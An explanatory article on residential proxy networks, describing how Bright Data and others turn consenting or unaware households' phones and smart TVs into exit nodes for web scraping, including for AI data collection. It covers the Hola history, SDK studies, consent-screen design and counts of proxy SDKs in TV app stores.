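# Residential proxy networks and the use of consumer devices to collect data for AI

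## What a residential proxy is and why scrapers use one

A residential proxy is a service that relays a customer's internet traffic through a device on a home connection, so that the traffic carries the household's IP address. The device can be a phone, a laptop, a streaming box or a television, and its owner may or may not have agreed to this use. Engineers call the device an exit node because the traffic reaches the open internet through it. The first companies to sell such access appeared around 2014, according to TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies*. Their customers have included retailers, advertisers, security firms and criminals. AI developers are newer customers who depend on scraping, the automated copying of web pages at scale, and many websites now block scrapers.

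Outsiders can only estimate how many homes take part. In 2017, Mi, Feng and colleagues bought access from five proxy companies and counted 6.18 million IP addresses in 238 countries and regions for *Resident Evil*, the first academic study of the business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that a single network, NetNut, has at least two million devices.

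### Why a home address passes more easily

An IP address is a number that computers on the internet use to find one another. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives large blocks of these numbers to five regional registries, which keep public directories of who holds each range. Anyone who runs a website can therefore look up who holds the address behind a request. A request from a cloud company's range probably comes from a program on a rented server, while one from a consumer broadband provider's range probably comes from a person at home.

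Rijo (2026), in *Explaining residential proxy*, calls a visitor's IP address "a crude trust signal" and says websites routinely block data-centre ranges because they are public and easy to classify, while consumer ranges mostly get through. Cloudflare, DataDome and HUMAN, which sell protection to websites, slow down or refuse requests from known cloud addresses, according to Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026). A scraper on a cloud server is therefore refused in places where the same scraper would get through on a home connection.

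Website operators could block home addresses too, but they would lose real visitors. Internet providers often put many customers behind one address, especially on mobile networks. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) uses Mali, Algeria and Ethiopia as test cases, because people there rely heavily on phones and addresses are scarce. Lists of bad addresses also go out of date quickly. *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, by the security company Silent Push, explains that a home line can be clean one hour and an exit node the next, with no prior record of abuse. Public blacklists and threat databases had flagged only 2.2 percent of the addresses that Mi and colleagues collected.

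### robots.txt and bot detection

Site owners use a file named robots.txt to state which automated visitors may fetch which pages, but it works only if whoever runs a crawler chooses to comply. Owners have still relied on it heavily since AI companies began collecting text. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor that would add consent and payment, recounts how restrictions on AI crawlers grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to more than 5 percent of the text in the web collections that researchers examined, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, cites measurements in which crawlers obeyed stricter rules less often. A scraper that poses as a household browser avoids such rules because it gives no crawler name to which they could apply.

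Websites use bot detection to tell automated visitors from people. Operators can check a visitor's IP address before the visitor has done anything. They also count the requests from each address, watch how visitors move through the site, and set puzzles such as CAPTCHAs. A large pool of home addresses weakens the first two checks, because each address looks like an ordinary visitor's and a scraper that switches constantly never sends enough requests from any one of them to exceed a limit. The scraper's behaviour on the site is harder to disguise. Relaying traffic through a home also leaves traces in timing, because the extra leg delays some parts of a connection more than others. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) cites research in which this difference was often large enough to identify proxy traffic.

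### What AI developers want from the web

Include Security lists four needs: text for pre-training, material for retrieval, live pages for agents, and search. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous body of text, so a developer who wants broad coverage has to copy pages from many sites. Training gives a model no information about later events, so developers have the finished model retrieve documents while it composes an answer. This requires search results and fresh copies of the linked pages.

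Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as comparing products or filling in forms, need the current version of a page. A training crawler that is blocked by one site can move on to the next, but an agent that cannot open the shop its user named has failed at the task. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which crawling triggered by user actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. This growth explains why proxy companies court AI developers, but it does not establish that any particular developer buys residential access.

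### Other customers

Many buyers have lawful reasons to view the web through a home connection. When the London investment firm EMK Capital bought control of Luminati, then the best-known company in the trade, it argued in *EMK acquires Luminati* (2017) that websites show different prices, advertisements and content to different visitors, and can recognise a competitor or an inspector by its IP address. A retailer comparing prices needs to see what shoppers see. An advertising network has to check for dishonest vendors who show malicious advertisements only to consumers, and a security firm may be looking for a fraudulent site that only certain kinds of visitors can see.

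Journalists and academics have the same need when they investigate questions such as whether a shop charges more in some towns than in others. Bright Data, formerly Luminati, said in 2021 that its users included universities and charities, and that more than 65 such organisations had joined a programme that gave them access and free support.

People disagree about how much of the traffic is of this kind, and most of those who offer an answer have a commercial interest in it. EMK was describing its own purchase. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025) reports a wide gap between the uses that proxy companies advertise and the traffic hCaptcha observed across tens of millions of addresses, but hCaptcha sells bot defence. Mi and colleagues, who sold neither proxies nor bot defence, found that detection engines classed 9.36 percent of the destinations as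 malicious. That figure would miss unwanted scraping, since scraping a shop against its owner's wishes would not make the shop a malicious destination.

### One request, from the customer to a television and back

Suppose an AI developer wants an online shop's current page as a visitor in Ohio would see it. The developer's scraper sends the request to a gateway, a server that the proxy company runs, along with a login and a choice of country or city. The gateway picks an exit node in that location, perhaps a television in a Columbus home. Proxy code in an app on the television passes the request to the shop's server. The server sends the page to the household's IP address, and the page travels back through the television and the gateway to the scraper. The gateway can pick another home for the next request, or keep the same one for a while if the site requires a visitor's address to stay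 the same from page to page. Clark and colleagues note that some services, mostly in China, let customers connect to the exit node without a gateway.

Each party sees a different part of this. The developer gets the page and deals only with the gateway. The proxy company knows the developer's account, the site requested and the home that carried the request. The shop's operator sees an address issued by a consumer provider in Ohio, which doesn't point to the developer. The household's internet provider sees a subscriber connecting to the shop's site. The device owner usually sees nothing, because the television may well be on standby.

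The customer pays the proxy company, usually by the gigabyte. Rijo cites an August 2026 survey of ten providers that found advertised prices between $0.49 and $4.90 per gigabyte. The proxy company pays the app maker for each person who downloads the app, according to the FBI's public warning *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). The device owner gets a free app or fewer advertisements but still pays for the broadband and electricity. The shop gets none of the fee and pays to serve the page.

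Televisions make better residential proxies than phones because they stay plugged in and connected to fast home Wi-Fi, and nobody watches what they do in standby. Include Security adds that owners who want to read the terms first have to scroll through them on the television screen with a remote control's arrow keys.

If a proxy customer commits fraud through a household's connection, the FBI warns, the household appears responsible, and websites may start to flag or block the family's own browsing. The exit node also sits inside the home's local network, the group of devices behind one router that strangers on the internet normally cannot reach. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that attackers can use that position to access the other devices.

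### How devices join a network

The most legitimate way to recruit devices is through ordinary apps. A proxy company offers app makers a proxy software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that turns the user's device into an exit node and earns the app maker money. The app, such as a game or screensaver, works as before. Google's researchers, quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026), call these SDKs the key to any residential proxy network because they bring in millions of devices. A consent screen is supposed to tell the user how the device will be used. Some apps show a clear one, others disclose the use in the terms of service, and some show nothing. Clark and colleagues, who assembled 3,781 Android apps with code from eight commercial networks, write that companies frequently deploy the software without meaningful consent, and cite earlier research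 that found misleading or missing consent dialogs.

Other apps exist only to share the device owner's "unused" bandwidth, and they pay the owner a small sum directly. Consent is clearest here, though what people agree to is often vague, and the FBI says that many of them do not realise criminals use their connection. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), an academic study of three such services, reports that its researchers bought access to PacketStream and IPRoyal, sent 58.5 million test requests and recorded 2.12 million different home IP addresses. Honeygain turned them down after a strict background check. Checks on who a customer is and what the customer will do with the network are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

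Malware can add a device to a proxy network without its owner's agreement. Criminals infect devices over the internet, hide the code in pirated games or free VPN apps, or load it onto cheap streaming boxes and digital picture frames before anyone buys them. The FBI cautions that even a factory reset may not remove preinstalled malware. A group of devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' informed agreement is called a botnet, and renting it out as a proxy network is one way to make money from it. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes a service that sold access to home routers hijacked with malware that had targeted devices in about 163 countries. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Residential Proxies Appendix* describes one criminal group whose hijacked devices were up for rent within minutes of infection.

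A buyer cannot easily tell which of these supplies a given connection comes from. Resellers sell access to another company's network, often under their own brand, which is known as white-labelling. Mi and colleagues discovered one case by accident when requests they had bought from IAPS Security came out through devices in Luminati's network. Luminati vetted its customers, but IAPS ran no background checks and took payment in bitcoin, so anyone Luminati would have refused could still use its network through IAPS. The researchers also found 237,029 internet-connected devices that they judged likely to be compromised, in pools whose operators said every participant was willing.

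Nine years later, the mixing had become routine. Google Threat Intelligence Group says with high confidence that many popular proxy brands resell NetNut's network, and that operators who lose their own devices in a crackdown start buying capacity from competitors. A proxy company's promise about consent therefore covers, at best, the devices it enrolled itself. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* mentions that some companies rent blocks of residential addresses from internet providers, a cleaner source that involves no household devices.

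### From Hola to Bright Data

The commercial model grew out of Hola, a free Israeli VPN. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's traffic through another computer, and people used Hola largely to watch video unavailable in their own country. Hola avoided the expense of servers by sending its users' traffic through one another's idle devices. In 2014 its owners began selling businesses access to the same devices as exit nodes, under the name Luminati.

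Few users knew of this until May 2015, when a flood of posts crashed the anonymous message board 8chan. The posts came from home and university addresses that were not on any blacklist, and traffic reached up to a hundred times the site's peak. Its founder, Fredrick Brennan, assumed somebody had rented a botnet. The attacker told him he had just signed up for a free trial of Luminati, according to The Register's *'Free' VPN Hola is LITERALLY flogging access to users' devices* (2015). Luminati was then advertising more than 9.7 million exit nodes at $20 per gigabyte.

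The dispute that followed was about what counts as agreement. Hola had said on its website that the service worked by "sharing the idle resources of its users", which was accurate but told most readers very little. Hackett (2015), in *You joined a botnet if you use this VPN service*, reports that the site did not mention Luminati until that week, when the company added an explanation and pointed to a paid version, at $5 a month, for people who did not want to take part. Brennan contrasted Hola with Tor, an anonymity network whose volunteers choose to run exit nodes and know what may pass through them. Ofer Vilenski, Hola's co-founder, conceded that not all users understood the arrangement, but said this was because most of them "just don't care". He also told The Register that a commercial network was safer than Tor because the company could trace a request to the paying customer and help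 the police, and that it had tightened its screening. His defence addressed the risk of abuse but left open whether people who had installed a free VPN had agreed to carry strangers' traffic for money.

The business survived the episode. According to EMK Capital's announcement, Hola sold a majority of Luminati in August 2017 in a deal that valued it at $200 million, and Vilenski stayed on as chief executive. Luminati renamed itself Bright Data in 2021. It says the old name reminded people of the Illuminati, the secret society of conspiracy theories, and that some customers had felt uncomfortable telling investors they used Luminati. The company now recruits exit nodes through an SDK that other firms build into their phone and television apps.

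## Bright Data's software in phone and television apps

Bright Data pays app makers a monthly fee for each user who agrees to let a device serve as an exit node. In February 2026, the journalist Janko Roettgers reported in *Your smart TV may be scraping the web for AI* that the company had pitched this arrangement to streaming services and that it resold the data it gathered to buyers including companies that train AI models. About two years earlier, Bright Data's chief product officer, Ariel Shulman, had told a streaming industry webinar that the software worked "silently in the background" and that users "don't actually see or don't feel anything".

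Security researchers have since analyzed the software twice. Include Security and an independent researcher known as Buchodi published a study of the iPhone version on 5 June 2026. Mnemonic, a Norwegian security firm, examined games on a Samsung television and published its findings on 3 August. Both teams report that the software, unlike malware, asks for consent before it relays anything. They disagree with Bright Data about how much users are told before they press "accept".

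### What the iPhone version does

The researchers began the June study by reverse engineering the SDK, working out how it operates from the finished program, without its source code. They also ran apps containing it, including XYO COIN, accepted the consent screen and recorded 30 days of traffic. Whenever a user opens such an app, the SDK downloads a settings file that determines when the device may relay traffic and how much. Anyone who knows an app's public details can download the same file, so Include Security could read the rules directly instead of guessing them from the phone's behaviour.

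Bright Data tells device owners that an idle monitor restricts its use of a device while they are using it. But in the settings that the researchers read, a phone counted as idle when its battery held at least 20 percent, its processor use was below 70 percent and its memory use was below 90 percent, even if the screen was on or the owner was on a call. A phone could therefore relay a stranger's request while its owner was reading a message during a call. The owner would probably notice no slowdown, because the thresholds do measure whether the phone has capacity to spare.

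Bright Data gave its fullest reply to the study in Techopedia's *Smart Televisions Loan Residential Bandwidth to AI Data-Scraping Projects*. It accepted that the researchers had described the SDK's basic function accurately, and said the software was designed to run only when a device was idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi. But the settings allowed relaying on battery power. Bright Data's *How much data does the Bright SDK consume?* also gives a separate limit of 20 MB a day for mobile connections, which would be unnecessary if the SDK ran only on Wi-Fi.

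While connected, the phone keeps sending Bright Data its battery level, processor and memory load, and network type, along with whether it is roaming, whether the screen is on, whether a call is in progress, and which app contains the SDK. The company needs some of this to avoid draining the battery or running up a roaming bill. But someone who has read that Bright Data collects nothing personal except an IP address is unlikely to expect the phone to report when they are on a call. Whether these reports count as personal data depends on data protection law.

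Include Security makes a weaker case when it describes one setting as "cross-platform identity stitching". The setting links the names of the iPhone, Windows and Mac versions of an app called EarnApp, not people or devices, so it alone does not show that Bright Data follows anyone from one device to another. The company also says it cannot tell when the same person deletes and reinstalls an app.

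The company had a harder time dismissing the finding that its SDK sent relayed traffic outside the phone's VPN, straight over the Wi-Fi or mobile connection. People who turn on a VPN expect all their phone's traffic to go through it. The researchers noticed because their equipment intercepted all the SDK's other encrypted calls but not the relayed traffic. An employer who inspects staff phones through a company VPN would also miss this traffic.

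Bright Data told Techopedia that the behaviour was "a bug" and not an attempt to hide the SDK, and that an update would disconnect a device while its VPN was on. The word "bug" fits poorly, because the bypass had its own entry in the settings file and relied on a feature that Apple documents for developers, so a programmer must have chosen it. The company did have an ordinary commercial reason for that choice, since its customers pay to use household addresses and traffic sent through a VPN would reach websites from the VPN company's address instead.

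The researchers also criticised the security of the channel that carries the scraping jobs. Bright Data's server did not check that a connecting device was genuine, and it did not digitally sign its instructions to let devices verify their source. The researchers judged this less secure than the control channels of typical malware. Ordinary web encryption still protected the connection, and they do not report that anyone had exploited the weakness.

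Limits on relaying differed by country. By default, the SDK relayed up to 50 MB a day and 500 MB a month, and stopped when the battery fell to 20 percent. In Uzbekistan and Oman, it could relay up to 1 GB a day and 30 GB a month, 60 times the default monthly limit, and continue until a phone's battery fell to 1 percent. Limits in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were lower than the default. The researchers could only speculate about why the limits differed. Bright Data told the security news site The Hacker News that the high limits were temporary "legacy" rules and that it had since removed them. The SDK fetches its settings at each launch, so Bright Data can raise or lower a limit without showing the consent screen again.

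### From iPhones to a Samsung television

The code analyzed in the June study runs on iPhones, although the study's title refers to a television. The Hacker News pointed out that the study bases its claims about televisions on the platforms that Bright Data supports, the company's public list of partners and earlier reporting. The list names several makers of television apps, including Play.Works, CloudTV and Longvision. Include Security itself cautions that a name on the list shows only that an integration may have existed at some point, and that the only way to know whether an app contains the SDK today is to check that app. The iPhone settings are also a poor guide to how the SDK behaves on a television, which has no battery to protect and takes no phone calls.

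Mnemonic filled part of this gap by rooting a Samsung television, which means gaining full control of its operating system. Its researchers had little alternative, because almost all of a television's traffic is encrypted and an observer on the home network can see which servers it contacts but not why. Samsung locks the system down, partly to protect the copyright controls that film services rely on. The team used several techniques to get in, including desoldering the television's memory chip and reading its contents directly.

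The researchers focused on Play.Works, a company that adapts well-known games such as Pac-Man, Tetris and Space Invaders for televisions and claims installations in more than 400 million homes. They found Bright Data's SDK in the company's games, where it was usually inactive. When a viewer starts a game, the game contacts a Play.Works server, and the server's reply determines whether the SDK activates. The reply for a football-themed version of the puzzle game 2048 activated the SDK, and the consent screen appeared. The reply for Pac-Man left the SDK inactive, so installing that game did not turn the television into an exit node.

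That result covers only one moment in a fast-changing situation. In June, Trevor Sutter (2026) of the security firm Spur had published a Bright Data consent screen from a Pac-Man app on the same Samsung platform, in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*. Either Play.Works had since switched the SDK off or Sutter had captured a different version of the game. Mnemonic notes that it did its research while proxy apps were in the news, and that without older records it could not tell whether more games had been active before.

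Mnemonic first wrote that a simple change on a web server could activate more than 400 million exit nodes. According to the advertising news site PPC Land, an October revision says only that such a change could enable the SDK in Play.Works' apps. The later wording is more accurate because somebody in each home would still have to accept the consent screen. The 400 million is also Play.Works' own count across many makes of television and set-top box, some of which do not allow proxy software.

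### What passed through the exit node

In its laboratory, Mnemonic also watched the traffic that Bright Data sent through an exit node. It could not read the contents without breaking the encryption between the customer and the website, so it logged the server name requested in each connection. It published the fifty most frequent, which include TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn, Walmart, Etsy, PayPal and the airline Norwegian. Around ten belong to advertising and measurement services, which a browser contacts automatically when it loads a full page.

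Mnemonic judged that most of the traffic looked legitimate on the surface, but noted that people may disagree about what "legitimate" means here. Much of it appeared to feed the ready-made datasets that Bright Data sells, such as LinkedIn profiles and shop prices. The traffic also included connections to Google and Microsoft login servers. The timing of these requests suggested that they were more likely a by-product of collecting LinkedIn profiles than attempts to take over accounts, which the researchers had first suspected.

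The only sign of AI training that Mnemonic found was a set of requests to an online books site at the University of Pennsylvania, which it says "suggests possible AI training data collection". This is weak evidence, because many kinds of reader use a library of free books, and a server name does not identify the customer or the purpose. Mnemonic also saw only a tiny share of the network's traffic. It cites Spur's estimate that Bright Data had about 9.5 million exit nodes worldwide in July 2026.

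Seven of the fifty names on the list belong to servers that deliver YouTube video, so some customers were probably fetching video as well as web pages. A few others appear to serve the apps of particular products, including one from Growatt, which makes equipment for solar panels. Bright Data told The Hacker News that its SDK reaches only approved domains, and it describes the data collected as public web data. The Growatt server does not obviously fit that description, although its name does not show what anyone requested from it.

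### "Occasionally" and 200 gigabytes

Petflix, an app for Roku televisions, became the standard example of how Bright Data asks for consent. The app offered fewer advertisements to viewers who let Bright Data "occasionally use your device's free resources and IP address" to download public web data. According to the consent screen, Bright Data would use the address only for approved business purposes and would collect no other personal information. Include Security compared the word "occasionally" with the SDK's settings, which allowed 200 GB of relayed traffic a month on Wi-Fi. Bright Data equates 500 MB with about ten minutes of streamed video, so 200 GB would be roughly 67 hours.

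The comparison combines a Roku screen with an iPhone's settings, and Bright Data says it stopped supporting Roku long ago. The 200 GB figure is also a maximum, so it doesn't show how much data a typical household relays. Bright Data told Techopedia that this maximum was theoretical and that a device on Wi-Fi relayed an average of 50 MB a day. The company's help page gives another maximum, 500 MB a day. The published figures, converted to 30-day months, are as follows:

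| Figure | Amount in 30 days | Share of 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi ceiling in the SDK's settings | 200 GB | 100% |
| Ceiling on Bright Data's help page (500 MB a day) | 15 GB | 7.5% |
| Average stated by Bright Data (50 MB a day) | 1.5 GB | 0.75% |
| Default monthly cap in the SDK's settings | 0.5 GB | 0.25% |

If Bright Data's average is right, the 200 GB figure greatly exaggerates the traffic most households carry, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that average across the network. Include Security lists both the 200 GB ceiling and the 500 MB default cap without explaining how one file can contain both. If the average is correct, the 500 MB cap cannot apply to Wi-Fi, because the average device would use three times that amount. The cap may have been meant for mobile connections, but the study describes it as applying to traffic over the user's home internet.

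Bright Data's own statements also conflict. According to its help page, the SDK switches itself off "in all cases" when it reaches the daily limit, which would hold a device to 15 GB a month. But the company told Techopedia, as evidence that heavy use is rare, that three devices had exceeded 100 GB in the previous 30 days. Each of those devices averaged more than 3.3 GB a day, over six times the published limit. The two statements agree only if the limit applies to each app separately and those devices ran several apps with the SDK.

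The help page's figure also covers only what a device downloads. An exit node downloads each page it relays and then uploads it, so a device that downloaded the full 500 MB in a day would add about 1 GB to the household's traffic. This matters mainly to the many families with a monthly data allowance.

"Occasionally" is a poor description even at the average rate. On another help page, Bright Data compares its use of a device to "a few web pages per day", but 50 MB is closer to twenty pages of ordinary size. The average also doesn't show how often a device is used, since a scraper can make many small requests within 50 MB. The text that Bright Data now prescribes for apps that design their own consent screen on Samsung televisions omits "occasionally" but gives no figure in its place, so a viewer cannot tell whether the data used will equal half an hour of video a month or 67 hours.

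### What the screen asks, and how

On the Pac-Man screen that Sutter found, viewers could either keep the advertisements or remove them by letting the app use the television's connection for what was described as web indexing. This is a real choice, and a fairer one than Hola offered its users in 2015. Bright Data says that people who decline can always keep using an app. A well-informed viewer with unlimited broadband might think 1.5 GB a month a fair exchange for a game without interruptions. At the advertised prices that Rijo cites, that much data would sell for between about 70 cents and seven dollars.

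Critics object that few viewers are well informed. Sutter argues that most people do not understand what it means to sell access to their home IP address, and that they soon forget a prompt they read once with a remote control in hand. Include Security adds that the screen does not convey that a paying customer is about to send scraping traffic through the home. "Web indexing" is what a search engine does when it catalogues pages, and the phrase does not indicate that strangers will appear to websites as members of the household.

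Bright Data encourages app makers to emphasize the reward when they ask users for consent. In its *Tizen SDK Integration Guide* for developers of Samsung television apps, the company requires a standard explanation and a link to its policies, and it reviews each app's screens before approving them. But it lets developers choose the button labels. Users can agree by pressing "Remove Ads" or "Get the app for free", and decline by pressing "I prefer to see ads". The company asks developers to avoid "opt in" and "opt out" because "We always prefer speaking value to users". A person in a hurry could think the screen was only about advertisements and not realize that it concerned their internet connection.

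App makers can also ask users again after they refuse. Sutter complains that proxy companies "ask once, and then never again", which is true of people who accept. Bright Data's *Best practices for maximizing revenue* (2022) told developers that they needed a user's agreement only once but could ask again if the user declined, preferably in a different context. In the version that the Samsung guide describes for apps without a settings menu, the consent screen returns by default after someone who has opted out restarts the app three times. However, that version also shows a small notice about the setting for ten seconds whenever the viewer starts the app again.

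Bright Data requires every app to let users opt out and told Techopedia that doing so takes two steps "with no friction". Yet in the Samsung guide it allows developers to add a dialog to "discourage the user from opting out", for example by warning that the advertisements will return. The 2022 guide suggested offering players 500 extra coins to stay, or telling them they would lose virtual goods if they left, though it called the reward "nicer and more effective" than the penalty.

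One of Bright Data's main arguments is that its dedicated consent screen protects users, who meet it "as its own moment of decision" and not in the middle of a long setup process. In its 2022 guide, the company gave developers a commercial reason for the same design. It said that showing the screen in a chain of dialogs "significantly hurts conversion", meaning that fewer people accept. A separate screen may well serve both purposes. But the company also advised developers on timing and rewards to get more people to accept, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that people understood the offer.

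Relaying also continues after the viewer leaves the app. Mnemonic found that accepting the consent screen on the Samsung television started a background service, which kept running when the user switched to something else. Three consent screens that Sutter reproduces disclose this, but the text that Bright Data prescribes for custom screens on Samsung televisions does not. Opting out or deleting the app stops the relaying, but the owner has to remember that a game they no longer play may still be running the service.

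### Who accepts for the household

Anyone holding the remote control of a shared television can consent to the software. Mnemonic's researchers could easily imagine a child pressing the button just to get back to the game, and Sutter raises the same concern about minors. Neither documents an actual case, but the kind of games involved makes one likely. For example, the settings that Play.Works supplied for its football puzzle gave it a G rating, for a general audience.

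Bright Data has several rules meant to keep children out of its network. Its *Bright SDK Acceptable Partnership Policy* bars developers from putting the SDK in apps that target children under 13, and the company gives its own apps an age rating of 13 or over. The ban does not cover games suited to all ages, such as Pac-Man. Bright Data also told Techopedia that if a customer has turned on parental controls, the consent screen never appears and the device never becomes an exit node, but its *Does Bright SDK work if parental controls are enabled?* describes that check only for Apple's mobile devices. For other platforms, Bright Data promises in the partnership policy only that the SDK will be unavailable where the platform has parental controls and the company can identify the user as under 13. A shared television seldom provides the user's age, and many parents never turn the controls on.

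One member of a household cannot simply consent for the others. If a lodger or a teenager accepts the offer, the traffic appears to come from the person who pays for the broadband, who never saw the consent screen. On a phone, the person who accepts is usually the owner and often uses their own bandwidth, but on a television the reward goes to whoever is playing, while the whole household shares the connection, its reputation with websites and any risk to other devices on the local network.

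### Bright Data's defence of its model

Bright Data's chief executive, Or Lenchner, told The Hacker News that the owner of each device in its network said yes, "understood what they were saying yes to", and can change their mind at any moment. The two studies support part of this claim. The researchers saw consent screens, and neither team reported a failed opt-out. They did not test whether people understood what they had agreed to, and Bright Data has offered no user survey showing that they did.

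The company relies heavily on outside audits. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, that the accounting firm PwC had completed a second independent audit of its practices. It told Techopedia that PwC had confirmed that every user must opt in and receives something in return, and that the company reviews apps before publication. It also holds security certifications. An auditor can establish from records and software that the consent screen appears and that the SDK waits for an answer. Many proxy companies cannot show that much. However, these findings concern only procedure, and the critics already accept that the procedure exists.

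Bright Data also says in its defence that it vets every customer and approves only verified business, research and journalistic uses. It adds that the SDK never logs in with a user's credentials, posts reviews or sends email, and that the company monitors websites and stops if its traffic affects them. Mnemonic's researchers found no clear sign of an attack in their small sample, which gives these claims some support. Sutter notes that device owners have no practical way to check them, because the traffic is encrypted and the television shows nothing. Bright Data's approval of a use does not mean that the website has approved it. Someone who agrees to the download of "public web data" has probably not considered that the site's owner may be trying to keep scrapers out.

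Of the safeguards, Mnemonic's findings cast the most doubt on app review. Bright Data promises in its partnership policy to review every app before connecting it to the network and to re-examine approved apps from time to time. But the Pac-Man app that Samsung distributed was about twenty lines of code that loaded the game from a Play.Works server, and Play.Works could replace the game or the consent screen at any time after a review. Bright Data is better placed than a television maker to respond, because the SDK has to connect to its servers and it can cut off an app that breaks the rules, but it would first have to notice the change.

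According to PPC Land, Bright Data did not reply to questions from the news site TechCrunch before Mnemonic's study came out. Its marketing chief, Yanay Sela, said afterwards that the company was committed to the highest standards of compliance, security and ethical use. Neither Samsung nor LG has published how many households accepted a proxy screen on their televisions.

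## Proxy apps in the LG and Samsung television stores

On 22 June 2026, the security firm Spur reported that it had found a proxy SDK in 2,058 (34 percent) of the 6,038 app packages it downloaded for LG and Samsung televisions. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the share was more than 42 percent for LG's apps and more than a quarter for Samsung's, and that Bright Data supplied most of the SDKs on both platforms.

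A package is the bundle of files that a television downloads when somebody installs an app. Sutter explains that Spur unpacked each one and searched it for file names, service names and similar traces of known SDKs. The SDKs came from the proxy companies Bright Data, Massive and Oxylabs. Oxylabs works with app makers through its subsidiary Honeygain. This method let Spur check thousands of apps without running them or trusting their store descriptions.

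Spur sells proxy detection to businesses, so it benefits when people worry about proxies. However, it showed its findings to the three companies before publication, and none of them disputed the count in the replies that Sutter summarises. Bright Data said its consented networks were "intentionally discoverable".

### What a matching file proves

A match proves only that the package contained proxy code when Spur downloaded it, not that any viewer had accepted the offer or that any traffic had passed through a television. Mnemonic's Pac-Man game, for example, contained a dormant SDK. Sutter's introduction says the 2,058 apps "were selling your IP address", which is more than the method can show. PPC Land made a similar mistake in a headline about Samsung's apps, which originally said that the apps route traffic. On 2 November it changed the headline to say that Spur had found SDKs in them.

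The percentages also give every app equal weight, regardless of how many people have installed it, so the share of televisions with a proxy app could be much higher or lower than 34 percent. Sutter gives no installation figures and does not explain how Spur chose the packages.

The count may also miss some apps, because Spur looked for only three companies' SDKs and an app can load more code from a server after installation. Massive conceded to Spur that television owners have no practical way to verify what its SDK relays. It said this was "in part by design", because it wanted the software to demand little of them.

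### Who publishes the apps

Accounts named Bright Data, Bright Data Ltd and Bright SDK published 367 of the 2,058 apps, about 18 percent, and Honeygain published another 16. The remaining 1,675 had other publishers, though a different name does not prove that a publisher is independent. Slashdot, summarising a report in The Verge, said Bright Data had more than 200 of its own apps in LG's store in February 2026.

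Sutter thinks many of these apps exist mainly to run the SDK, and calls them "thin shovelware games, screensavers, and utility shells". Bright Data published 367 apps itself, which supports this view, since a company that sells proxy access and scraped data has little other reason to publish hundreds of television apps. This also weakens its promise to review every app before connecting it to the network, because it was reviewing its own apps.

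Screensavers suit proxy SDKs because people choose them for a quiet picture, such as a fish tank or a clock, which advertisements would spoil. A proxy SDK earns money without showing anything and, unlike an advertisement, does so even when nobody is looking at the screen.

*Your Phone is My Proxy* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) recorded what proxy companies paid phone app developers. In June 2019, the rate was $300 a month for every 10,000 users, and from September it was $500, or five cents per user. Luminati, now Bright Data, offered $50,000 a month per million users, while a company that bought data about app users offered at most $6,600. At the later proxy rate, a simple app with 10,000 monthly users would have earned $6,000 a year. Television rates may differ, but these sums show why a developer might publish many cheap apps instead of one good one.

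### Earlier counts

Researchers first measured the business by counting home IP addresses. Mi and colleagues collected the 6.18 million IP addresses in *Resident Evil* after they spent $2,800 and sent 62 million requests through the proxy services to their own website. Each request used a unique web address, so the researchers could match it to the IP address it came from. They judged that 95 percent of the IP addresses were residential, based on registration records and other clues.

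Later totals are higher. The 2021 study recorded 8.19 million addresses from nine services during 2019, and Bitsight observed 53 million exit nodes in 55 days in early 2026. These figures do not show how fast the business grew, because the teams watched different services for different periods. They also overstate the number of devices, since internet providers often give a household a new address. Companies' own totals need even more caution. Bright Data claims 150 million residential proxies worldwide, according to Roettgers, while Spur's estimate for July 2026 was about 9.5 million.

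The 2021 study also searched app files, much as Spur did later. Its researchers identified 38 proxy companies, found that four of them offered SDKs for Android phones, and derived 51 text signatures to identify the SDKs' code. They then searched two million packages drawn at random from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. The packages came from 1.3 million different apps, and 963 of those apps contained at least one of the four SDKs.

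That is fewer than one phone app in a thousand, compared with one television app in three in Spur's count. The figures are not strictly comparable, because AndroZoo holds many old and abandoned apps and the searches took place about seven years apart. But differences in method are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Television stores offer far fewer apps than phone stores, so a few publishers who release apps in bulk can account for much of the catalogue. Bright Data's own 367 apps make up 6 percent of those Spur downloaded.

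Even a small share of apps can reach many people. Only 171 of the 963 phone apps were still on Google Play when the researchers checked in autumn 2019, but together they had about 309 million installations. The 59 that contained Luminati's SDK accounted for 229 million of those.

Mi and colleagues also ran a sample of the apps they had flagged, which Spur did not report doing. All 50 relayed traffic. Some connections belonged to none of the four companies, and the researchers traced them to an unknown SDK that asked for no consent and relayed about 1 GB a day. Their file search had missed this SDK because they did not yet know what to look for, and Spur's search would miss unknown SDKs for the same reason.

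Bright Data's critics question whether people understand what they accept, and the study included a small test of this. The researchers showed 50 volunteers a consent dialog from one of the four companies and asked what it meant. Only 10 percent said the app might relay traffic through their phone. After the researchers explained what a proxy was, 72 percent called the dialog "not at all clear", and 34 percent said no reward would make them willing to take part. Luminati's dialog at the time mentioned only using some of the device's "resources". The company's television screens now mention the IP address and web data, so people might understand them better, but the result is a reason to test the new wording rather than assume it works.

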